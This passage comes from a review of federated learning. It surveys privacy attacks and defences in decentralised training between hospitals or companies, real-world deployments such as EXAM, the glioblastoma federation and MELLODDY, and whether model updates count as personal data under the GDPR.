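2. Neighbours that read one another's updates
3. Neighbours that use secure aggregation
4. A coordinator that uses secure aggregation

Without secure aggregation, the average share of a coordinator's information that a curious silo learns equals the share of possible links between silos that exist. A ring of ten silos has 10 of 45 possible links, so a curious silo learns on average 22% of what a coordinator would. If every silo is linked to every other, it learns 100%.

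The safest arrangement in this ranking still has a coordinator. The averages also leave out how many parties might snoop. If each party has a 1% chance of snooping, a silo's update has a 1% chance of exposure with a coordinator, 2% in a ring and 8.6% in a fully connected group of ten.

### How a neighbour isolates an update

Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, argue that a participant can become as powerful as a central server. Gradient inversion requires a gradient and the weights at which the silo computed it. A coordinator has both, while a neighbour receives only the model after training. But the victim started training from the average of the models it had just received, so an attacker who received the same models can calculate those starting weights.

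Suppose hospital B exchanges models with A and C, while A exchanges models with B, C and D. In the last round, A sent 3, B sent 6 and C sent 9. B averages these, takes one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 and sends 5.6. Hospital A has all three numbers, so it can calculate B's average, (3 + 6 + 9)/3 = 6, and then B's gradient, (6 − 5.6)/0.1 = 4.

If A doesn't know who B's neighbours are, it can try different combinations and keep the one that leaves the smallest change. A needs to be B's neighbour for only two consecutive rounds. In the first round it doesn't need the other models, because everyone normally starts from the same weights.

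An attacker who sees only some of B's neighbours can subtract an approximate average instead. Pasquini and colleagues tested this membership attack and simpler ones on image datasets divided at random among simulated users. At the same level of overfitting, attacks on neighbours' models worked better than attacks on the average that a FedAvg participant receives. This advantage disappeared once all the users' models were the same.

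Until then, each model mostly reflects nearby data. In a chain of five users, the last user's update has a weight of 1/54 when it reaches the first user, compared with 1/2 for the update from the first user's neighbour. Adding links reduces this imbalance, and it made membership inference harder in a group of 36, but it also gives an attacker more models to subtract.

A malicious neighbour can go further and choose the victim's weights. If B is about to average its own 6 with C's 9 and A's model, A can send 3 × 100 − 6 − 9 = 285 to make the average exactly 100. A can then carry out the active attacks that otherwise require control of the coordinator. This calculation requires A to send its model last, but Pasquini and colleagues got comparable results using the previous round's models.

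They conclude that matching the protection of the central design requires secure aggregation and a fully connected network, in which every user handles as much traffic as a server. That much traffic is a serious problem for a thousand phones, but five hospitals can handle it.

### Recovering data from silos further away

A silo can also learn about silos it never contacts. *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) treats every message as an equation whose unknowns are the silos' private values. The attacker needs to know the network and the averaging weights.

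In the ring of four silos from the previous section, A, B, C and D start with 0, 4, 8 and 12, and A has no link to C. In the first exchange, A receives B's 4. B then averages the values of A, B and C and sends A the result, which is also 4. A calculates C's value as 3 × 4 − 0 − 4 = 8.

Secure aggregation between neighbours does not prevent this. A would then learn only that B and D add up to 16, but after the second exchange it could still calculate C's exact value, 8, even though A and C have no link.

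Training is harder to attack because gradients change from round to round. El Mrini and colleagues assume each silo's gradient stays roughly constant, then look for the gradients that best fit all the messages. On a line of 31 simulated participants with the attacker at one end, they recovered recognisable images from up to 28 steps away with a simple model and up to 26 with a small convolutional network.

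These tests favoured the attacker because each participant held one image, the learning rates were tiny, and the attack began when training was nearly complete. A hospital that trains for many steps on thousands of patients would be much harder to attack, and an attacker who recovered its update would still have to invert it, which is difficult.

The network's shape had a large effect on how much attackers could recover. In tests of averaging alone, they recovered more values in denser networks, and attackers with many neighbours recovered more than those with few. Adding a participant to a network of four exposed everyone in one example, while in another, adding one greatly reduced the share of participants exposed. The equations' coefficients depend only on the network, so before sharing any data, a consortium can check which silos' values averaging would expose.

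### A protocol that hides the gradients

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Privacy Advantages of Decentralized Federated Learning via Distributed Optimization*, prove an advantage for a different kind of serverless protocol. The silos solve a joint optimisation problem that requires neighbours to end up with the same model, rather than averaging their models. Each pair of neighbours keeps extra numbers that pull their models together. They choose random starting values for these numbers, send them once over an encrypted connection, and afterwards send only the changes.

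An observer who doesn't know the starting values can calculate a silo's gradient plus an unknown constant. Suppose the gradients in three rounds are 20, 12 and 7, and the constant is 100. The observer calculates 120, 112 and 107, which shows that the gradient fell by 8 and then by 5, but not how large it was. The observer also learns the sum of the gradients over each connected group of honest silos, because their constants cancel.

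A theorem shows that removing the central server leaks no more information than using a coordinator that reads every gradient. This holds even if silos collude or someone eavesdrops, provided that all silos follow the protocol. In tests with neural networks, images reconstructed from gradient differences were worse than those from full gradients, especially late in training.

There is no advantage if only one honest silo remains, since the sum is then that silo's gradient. There is also no advantage for logistic regression on a single record. In the earlier example, a patient aged 63 gave a weight gradient of 12.6 for age and a bias gradient of 0.2. If these fall to 9.45 and 0.15 in the next round, the differences are 3.15 and 0.05, and dividing the first by the second still gives the patient's age, 63.

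The constant also stays the same throughout training. If the final model fits a silo's records almost perfectly, the silo's last gradient is close to zero. An observer could then, in principle, read off the constant and recover all the earlier gradients.

### How far do the papers disagree?

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different protocols and adversaries.

| Work | What silos exchange | Who is curious | Main comparison |
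|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | Models, averaged with neighbours | Any participant, including malicious ones | An ordinary FedAvg participant, and a coordinator |
| El Mrini and colleagues | The same | Participants who know the network | None; they test what an attacker can recover |
| Ji and colleagues | Gradients, averaged with neighbours | One participant, during one exchange | A coordinator, with and without secure aggregation |
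| Yu and colleagues | Changes in the extra numbers | Colluding participants and eavesdroppers | A coordinator that reads every gradient |

Removing the coordinator can reduce what the most powerful observer sees while increasing what the other participants see. Yu and colleagues say that differences in method make their results difficult to compare directly with Pasquini's. Their theorem also gives no reason to prefer their protocol to a coordinator with secure aggregation, which sees the sum of the silos' gradients but not how each one changes.

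Ji's and El Mrini's results conflict on silos that are not neighbours. Ji's protocol repeats the averaging many times, but the proof covers only what a silo receives in one exchange. El Mrini's attack uses the later exchanges, so the 22% figure for a ring can be far too low.

Ji and colleagues also criticise Pasquini's team for assuming an honest server and relying on one unreliable membership test. The first criticism is only partly fair, because Pasquini's team also compared participants with a curious server. The second is more serious, because Ji and colleagues got inconsistent results when they ran two membership tests.

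Touat, Nicolas and colleagues (2024) found in *Exposing the Vulnerability of Decentralized Learning to Membership Inference Attacks* that leakage depends heavily on how well the network mixes models. Changing neighbours during training made membership inference harder in sparse networks but made little difference in dense ones. Non-IID data made membership inference easier, which is a concern for hospitals whose data differ. Their attacker saw every model and tuned its test using the victim's own records, so the results are closer to a worst case. El Mrini and colleagues warn that changing neighbours may help an attacker reconstruct data, because the attacker then connects directly to more silos.

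### Encryption and noise without a server

Secure aggregation is weaker in a sparse network because different silos receive different sums. Suppose three colluding silos learn that the updates of A and B add up to 12, those of B and C to 10, and those of A and C to 8. No single sum reveals an individual update, but by combining all three, the colluding silos can calculate that A's update is (12 + 8 − 10)/2 = 5.

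*When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) showed that such an attack can work even if the colluders don't know which updates went into each sum, or with what weights. The same unknown weights apply to every number in the models, and methods from code-breaking can recover them. The researchers extracted individual updates in image, table and text tasks, then used them to reconstruct training data. The attack needs sums that differ, so it fails in a network where everyone receives the same total.

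The other option is to add noise, and newer methods need less of it. Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization*, account for how the same noise reappears in successive messages. For an attacker who sees only its own messages, their upper bound on privacy loss is much lower than earlier bounds, by a factor of 100 or more for participants at least three links apart.

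In MAFALDA-SGD, each participant coordinates its own noise across training steps. On house-price data spread over 148 participants, this reduced test loss by an average of 31% compared with other private methods at the same ε. It could also reach a given loss with half the ε. Its privacy guarantee holds even if an attacker reads every message. The house-price records were divided among participants at random, so the 31% reduction may not carry over to hospitals whose patients differ.

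DPDL, from Yuan and colleagues, is designed for non-IID data. A silo sends its model to its neighbours, which calculate gradients on their own records, clip them, add noise and send them back. The silo then adjusts each gradient according to how closely its direction matches that of the silo's own. The clipping and noise protect the returned gradients, but the adjustment may give less influence to a neighbour whose patients are unusual, as with robust aggregation.

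### Updates on a permanent ledger

Storing readable updates on a shared ledger would remove the main privacy argument for decentralisation, because every member could read all of them. Encryption helps only while the keys stay secret and nobody breaks it. An attacker who copies the ledger today can wait for a leaked key or a better inversion method. Differential privacy does not weaken in this way, because its limit on what an attacker can learn also applies to future attacks.

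Permanent storage also makes deletion difficult. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, and a hospital cannot safely assume that an update is anonymous. The blockchain designs described earlier keep the models off the chain and record only hashes or short summaries on it. A hospital can then delete its model file, but other members may have copies.

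Even a hash can be used to confirm a guess, because someone who knows all but one of the values behind a short entry can hash each possibility for the missing value and look for a match. Adding a long secret random number before hashing prevents this. A ledger may also reveal who exchanges models with whom, which El Mrini and colleagues give as one reason to assume that attackers know the network.

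### A choice for five hospitals

Suppose five hospitals, A to E, contribute equally and follow the protocol, but some may try to infer the others' data from what they receive. In the table, the ring runs in alphabetical order and the hospitals take turns as aggregator.

| Arrangement | Who can read A's update | What two colluding hospitals learn about the other three | Model transfers per round |
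|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator | Their sum | 10 |
| Coordinator, secure aggregation | Nobody | Their sum | 10 |
| Elected aggregator | Each of the other four in turn | Every update, in the rounds when one of the two aggregates | 8 |
| Elected aggregator, secure aggregation | Nobody | Their sum | 8 |
| Gossip in a ring | B and E, and possibly the others by calculation | At least two updates | 10 |
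| Gossip in a ring, secure aggregation | Nobody directly | In the first round, two updates if the two are neighbours, otherwise only two sums | 10 |
| Everyone connected, secure aggregation | Nobody | Their sum | 20 |

The ring stays weak even with secure aggregation. If neighbours A and B collude, A learns the sum for A, B and E, while B learns the sum for A, B and C. They can then subtract their own updates to recover those of E and C in the first round.

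If the hospitals can agree on an outside organisation to run the server, a coordinator with secure aggregation is the best choice. It hides individual updates as well as any other arrangement in the table, and it is simpler to run. If they cannot agree, they can take turns as aggregator and still use secure aggregation. The aggregator then learns no more than the other hospitals can work out from the joint model. The hospitals should compare signed model hashes before sending updates, because each of them could send out altered models when it is the aggregator, which happens every fifth round.

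Gossip in a ring would only make sense if connecting every pair of hospitals were impractical, which is unlikely with five. It also requires each hospital to add more noise. Under the rule described earlier, to protect against one colluder, each hospital must add 0.58σ when the sum covers all five hospitals, but the full σ when it covers only three.

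## What happens when real organisations try it?

Organisations have trained accurate models together, but their gains over training alone vary widely. Small hospitals have often gained a lot, while organisations with plenty of data have gained little. People who run these projects report more trouble with law, incentives and incompatible records than with the training algorithm.

Few real projects have a model trained on pooled data to compare against, because organisations that could pool their records would have less reason to use federated learning. The main comparison is therefore with models that each organisation trains on its own data alone, although one of the best-known studies mostly used a different comparison.

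### Oxygen needs at 20 institutions

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that 20 institutions on four continents trained during the pandemic. EXAM uses a chest X-ray and 19 items from a patient's record, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, to predict how much oxygen support the patient will need 24 and 72 hours after arriving at the emergency department. The institutions had 16,148 cases between them and did not carefully harmonise their records before training.

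Each institution also trained a model on its own data. The table shows the average AUROC for the 24-hour prediction.

| Tested on | Local-only models | EXAM |
|---|---|---|
| Each site's own patients | 0.795 | 0.920 |
| Patients from all the sites | 0.667 | 0.920 |

The first row matters most to a hospital deciding whether to join, because it will use the model on its own patients. The second row shows how poorly a model trained at one hospital can work at others. The paper's headline improvements of 16% and 38% are relative, equal to 12.5 and 25.3 percentage points.

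These gains contrast with the ventilator study from the first section, where federated models did worse on average than local ones. One likely reason is that EXAM includes a deep image network, which needs a lot of data, and the sites had only about 800 cases each on average. Sites with few severe cases also benefited. At one site where most patients were mildly ill, EXAM recognised more of the severe cases than the local model did and raised fewer false alarms.

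A small hospital could also borrow a model from a larger one instead of joining a federation. Dayan and colleagues compared EXAM with models from five Boston-area sites that had more data, and EXAM did markedly better at the small sites.

They then tested EXAM at three hospitals that had not helped to train it. It scored 0.944 for the 24-hour prediction and 0.924 for the 72-hour one. At the largest of the three, it flagged 95% of the patients who died or needed a ventilator within 24 hours, and cleared 88% of the others. All three hospitals were in Massachusetts, like the Boston sites that had contributed data, so this test gives little indication of how EXAM would perform in a country that took no part.

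NVIDIA, which makes FLARE, organised the study, and many of the researchers were employees who owned its stock. This is a reason to want independent teams to repeat the study, though it does not invalidate the results.

The researchers also found that EXAM performed about as well when the sites sent only 25% of their weight changes. They present this as a privacy measure. Sending fewer numbers gives an attacker less information, but it does not by itself provide the guarantee of differential privacy.

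### Brain tumours at 71 sites

The largest of the early medical projects trained a model to outline glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, which used scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. The federation had more sites than the groups considered here, but the study is useful because the federation grew in stages.

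| Model | Sites | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Public starting model | 16 | 231 |
| Preliminary joint model | 35 | 2,471 |
| Final joint model | 71 | 6,314 |

The researchers scored the models by the Dice coefficient, which measures, from 0 to 1, the overlap between the region a model marks and the region experts marked. On the sites' own validation cases, the public model scored 0.62 for the tumour core, the part relevant to surgery. The final model improved on this by 33%, to about 0.82. At six sites that took no part in training, the improvement was 27%.

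For the whole tumour, the paper's abstract reports an improvement of 23%, but the results section gives 16% on both sets of cases.

The 33% figure shows the value of having far more data than the public model's 231 cases. It does not show how much a hospital gained over training alone. Two other comparisons, on 154 cases from hospitals outside the federation, are less impressive:

- **More sites.** Going from 35 to 71 sites more than doubled the number of training cases but made no significant difference to the scores.
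- **Separate models.** The four largest sites each trained a model on their own data, starting from the public one. The final joint model did not score significantly higher than an ensemble of these four, which combines their outputs.

Pati and colleagues conclude from the second comparison that even large sites can benefit from collaboration. That is plausible, but an ensemble of four hospitals' models is already a collaboration, in which the hospitals share finished models once instead of sending updates in every round. The test may also have been too small to detect a modest advantage, or there may have been little left to gain, because the preliminary model's errors were already within the range of disagreement between human experts.

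The study did not compare its model with one trained on pooled data. Some of the same researchers had previously simulated federated training on this task and found almost the same accuracy as with pooled data.

One hospital, Site 48, contributed scans with wrong outlines. During training, the researchers could spot such errors only when the errors noticeably lowered the overall score. They found subtler ones afterwards by looking for sites where the joint model scored unusually badly. The European Union's guidance on federated learning identifies detecting such errors as a general difficulty, because nobody can compare one organisation's records directly with another's. The errors at Site 48 did not seem to harm the joint model, but Site 48 was only one of 71 sites. In a group of five, the same errors would probably have had much more influence.

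### Ten competing drug companies

MELLODDY showed that direct competitors can train models together. Ten pharmaceutical companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, built models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests, called assays. According to *MELLODDY* (2022), they used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements on over 21 million molecules, from over 40,000 assays. The project used multi-task learning, in which one model learns many kinds of prediction at once.

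The companies' updates were commercially sensitive, so the platform combined their gradients under cryptographic protection. It did this after every training iteration (*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*, 2023). If an iteration means one training step, combining gradients this often avoids drift but needs far more messages than FedAvg.

All ten companies got better models than they had trained alone, but a later review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, calls the gains modest. It gives figures for "relative improvement of proximity to perfection", which is how much of the gap between a model's score and a perfect score the new model closes.

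| Type of score | Companies' own models | Gap closed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.6–0.8 | 4% | 0.70 becomes 0.712 |
| R², the share of variation explained | 0.3–0.4 | 2% | 0.35 becomes 0.363 |

The federated models could also make confident predictions more often. Conformal efficiency, which measures this, rose by a median of 12%. The gains were markedly larger for assays of drug safety and of how the body processes a drug. Adding more data kept improving the models, but by less and less.

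Small gains are unsurprising for companies that already had enormous datasets. They may still be worthwhile for a company that screens millions of molecules, because a slightly better ranking could save many laboratory tests. The companies could not pool their data, so nobody can know how much more accurate a pooled model would have been.

### A cancer model for Denmark and Norway

An organisation's size and the type of model both affect how much it gains from federation. In the study of 21 Brazilian hospitals from the first section, small hospitals benefited most, and a neural network gained far more than logistic regression. Wichmann and colleagues also tried random forests, which make predictions by combining many decision trees. Combining the hospitals' forests into an ensemble, rather than averaging weights, raised AUROC by an average of 0.053 over local-only training, almost as much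 as the neural network gained.

Logistic regression has few weights, so a large organisation can often estimate them well from its own records. A 2026 project on colorectal cancer fits this pattern. In *Insights on Developing a Federated Machine Learning Prediction Model*, Wiqvist, Veeraragavan and colleagues used Danish and Norwegian registry data to predict which patients would die within a year of surgery. They converted both registries to a common format, trained a federated logistic regression model and compared it with models trained on each country's data alone. The table shows AUROC, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

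| Model | Danish patients | Norwegian patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | 0.805 (0.789–0.822) | 0.791 (0.763–0.816) | 0.014 |
| Denmark alone | 0.806 (0.789–0.823) | 0.791 (0.764–0.815) | 0.015 |
| Norway alone | 0.784 (0.766–0.801) | 0.802 (0.777–0.827) | 0.018 |

The researchers said that federated learning "improves generalizability", but these scores do not support that. The Danish model did as well as the federated one in both countries. The Norwegian model scored highest on Norwegian patients, so Norway may have lost a little accuracy by taking part, although the ranges overlap too much to be certain of this. Ellrott and colleagues warn that federated learning can cause unexpected imbalances in accuracy of this kind.

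The claim seems to rest on the last column, where the federated model has the smallest difference between countries. This difference is a poor measure of how well a model generalises, because a model that guessed at random would score 0.5 in both countries and have no difference.

On a second measure, based on precision and recall, the federated model's scores were more clearly consistent, differing by 0.14 between countries, compared with 0.24 for the Danish model and 0.40 for the Norwegian one. But each country's own model again scored highest on that country's patients.

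The federated and Danish models may be so alike because Denmark supplied most of the records, which would give it most of the weight in the average. The narrower uncertainty ranges for Danish patients suggest a larger Danish dataset.

The project shows that two national registries can be put into one format and used to train a joint model, but the software ran on a local network segment, so the test apparently did not include a live connection between institutions in the two countries. Wiqvist and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not validate the model on outside data or use it in a clinic.

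### Projects still being tested

Several newer projects are at an earlier stage. Seven European hospitals are testing DataTools4Heart, a federated cardiology platform, on real clinical data, according to ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* (September 2026). ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI* (September 2026) reports that Canada is supporting 14 projects with 55 partners.

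*A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, from Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform, describes a central hub connected to software inside each hospital. The hub receives only summaries of the data, such as table names, record counts and date ranges. A researcher can use these to find suitable hospitals, but must get approval from each one before sending it a model to train or a program to run. The paper acknowledges that even the summaries may reveal sensitive information.

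Rare diseases remain a common reason to federate. One example is anal cancer, the subject of *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*.

Drug companies have also continued to try federated learning. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes two arrangements that divide control differently. In FAITE, five companies are running a pilot on biologic drugs, such as antibodies, to test whether federated learning can work with data from different experiments and in different formats. In TuneLab, Eli Lilly has the central role. It gives others access to some of its models, and they let Lilly train those models on their data.

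### What people in these projects worry about

Research on federated learning concentrates on different problems from those that hold up real projects. Kuo and colleagues counted how often each of 12 challenges came up in their 21 interviews, conducted between May and September 2025, and in the 200 most cited papers on training between organisations. The papers focused on communication and on differences between the organisations' data, while the interviewees talked more about organisational barriers, starting with potential members who did not know what federated learning was.

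Privacy rules vary between countries, and sometimes between states or provinces. Each organisation's legal team has to approve the project, so a disagreement inside one organisation can delay all the others.

**Incentives.** The members with the least data often gain the most, and larger members may see this as unfair. Consortia usually avoid the problem by admitting organisations of similar size, asking for roughly equal contributions and giving everyone the final model. But choosing members by size can exclude the small hospitals that would benefit most. Researchers have designed algorithms to calculate what each member contributed, but the interviews turned up only one real-world use, by academics working outside the members' own network.

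**Data formats.** Organisations may use different names for the same field, such as "address" and "location". Even showing each other column names or a few sample records can require extra approval. One interviewee said that many companies still keep their data in Excel sheets and are not ready for any machine learning project.

Most interviewees knew that differences between organisations' data could impair training, but few worried about the effect on the model. When they mentioned differences, they often meant the number of records. Those who did worry suggested finding more varied data or tuning the training settings, but rarely suggested a specialised algorithm. This is consistent with the benchmarks described earlier, in which no specialised method reliably beat a well-tuned FedAvg.

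Differences between organisations' data may still do harm in practice. Kuo and colleagues point out that outside simulations, it is hard to tell whether such differences caused a poor result. A consortium without a pooled baseline may lose several points of accuracy without noticing. One software provider found it "slightly annoying" that clients wanted proof that a federated model was as good as a pooled one, even when they could not legally train the pooled one.

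Some projects fail before accuracy becomes an issue. One researcher described a project that collapsed because the researchers wanted the product more than the company did. That researcher had also built a fraud-detection prototype from industry-wide fraud rates, because the partner company would not reveal its own. In another project, hospital IT departments refused to give the team administrator access, so it expected to have to set up the software in person at some hospitals.

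### One coordinator and a contract

Every deployment that Kuo and colleagues heard about had one trusted coordinator, usually the member leading the consortium, sometimes with help from a software provider. Besides combining the models, the coordinator handled contracts and new members. Decentralised designs such as Swarm Learning are therefore much more prominent in research than in these deployments.

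One interviewee in finance said that outside clients wanted to deal only with the interviewee's organisation, not with one another. Such clients would probably dislike a system in which they exchanged models directly or took turns as aggregator. Another finance interviewee expected people to become less willing to trust a single party, and saw a possible role for blockchain.

All the projects also relied on contracts between organisations that already had a relationship. These contracts cover matters such as the training procedure, the data each member must supply, the use of the finished model and the penalties for breaking the rules. They cannot stop a member from sending a poisoned update, but they let the other members take action if there is proof of what happened. The signed records described earlier would help provide that proof.

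Some projects were working on homomorphic encryption or differential privacy, while others considered them unnecessary. A few interviewees mentioned homomorphic encryption mainly to say that it required too much computation for training. Adding up encrypted updates, however, took only seconds per round in the tests described earlier.

The sample limits how far these findings apply.

| Characteristic | Number of interviewees |
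|---|---|
| Worked for an organisation that owned data | 4 |
| Worked for a software or service provider | 10 |
| Worked in research | 7 |
| Focused on healthcare | 9 |
| Focused on finance | 3 |
| Based in the United States | 11 |
| Involved in a system already in production | 11 |

Only four people could speak directly for the hospitals and banks. Providers, the largest group, earn money by solving organisational problems, so they may be especially aware of them. The study also recruited people with experience of federated learning, so organisations that rejected it at the outset are probably missing.

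The comparison with the 200 papers has a weakness, because how often people mention a problem does not measure its importance. People may mention communication rarely because current projects are small. One interviewee described institutions with dozens or low hundreds of records each. Communication could be a much bigger obstacle for a consortium fine-tuning a large language model.

### Is an update personal data?

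One provider reassures potential members that no data leave their premises. Legally, that is accurate only if the model updates they send are not personal data, which the GDPR defines as information about an identified or identifiable person. If an update meets that definition, a hospital needs a legal basis to send it, much as it would to send patient records.

Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, considered this for two healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital. They wanted to train a joint model to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days. IMY advised them in autumn 2022 through a "regulatory sandbox", in which a regulator gives one project detailed guidance on how the law applies. It published these conclusions in March 2023:

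| Question | IMY's assessment |
|---|---|
| Can each provider train on its own patients' records? | Yes, there appears to be a legal basis |
| Does combining their models disclose personal data to the other provider? | Yes, in this case |
| Is that disclosure lawful? | Possibly, if the information is not secret, but patient data generally are |

IMY based its second conclusion on two kinds of attack, membership inference and model inversion. It thought it would be "possible, albeit cumbersome" for one provider to use them to obtain personal data from the other. IMY did not assess whether any exception to the secrecy rules applied, so the guidance did not settle whether the providers could go ahead. The guidance also did not cover patients' right to information or the principle of using no more data than necessary.

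IMY stressed that other forms of federated learning might lead to a different conclusion. The number of participants could matter, since two participants cannot hide their updates from each other even with secure aggregation. Ten hospitals that reveal only the sum of their updates would have a stronger argument that they disclose nothing about individual patients. That argument might still fail, because the sum and the finished model can also leak information.

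The European Union's 2025 guidance, written by the European Data Protection Supervisor and Spain's data protection authority, does not give a general answer either. It describes the technology and its possible effects, and is not a policy position of the Supervisor. It says that personal data may be present at three points:

- **Local training.** Records about people remain personal data when a hospital trains on them, so data protection law applies as usual.
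- **The updates.** The organisation responsible for the data must assess, case by case, whether anyone could extract information about a person from what the participants exchange.
- **The finished model.** This needs a separate assessment. The guidance refers readers to Opinion 28/2024 of the European Data Protection Board, which discusses when an AI model can count as anonymous and how an organisation can demonstrate this.

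With pooled training, only the finished model would need such an assessment. Federated learning also requires one for the updates, and the organisations should carry it out at the start of the project. But they share much less data than they would by copying their records to one place. According to the guidance, this can support the legal principle of data minimisation and reduce the damage from a breach.

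It is difficult to decide how practical an attack must be before it counts. IMY found a disclosure even though the attacks would be cumbersome. The European guidance says that reconstructing the original records may be impossible in most cases, but still calls for safeguards wherever it is possible. The experiments described earlier do not settle this question for every project.

A consortium can gather evidence for its own assessment by attacking its updates before real training begins. One hospital could train the agreed model on its own records, using the planned batch size and number of local steps, and then try to recover those records from the update. If the attack succeeds, the consortium needs stronger protection. If it fails, the result is useful but inconclusive, because someone may later find a better attack. A consortium would be safest treating its updates as personal data, and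 establishing a legal basis for exchanging them, until it has good evidence that they are not personal data.
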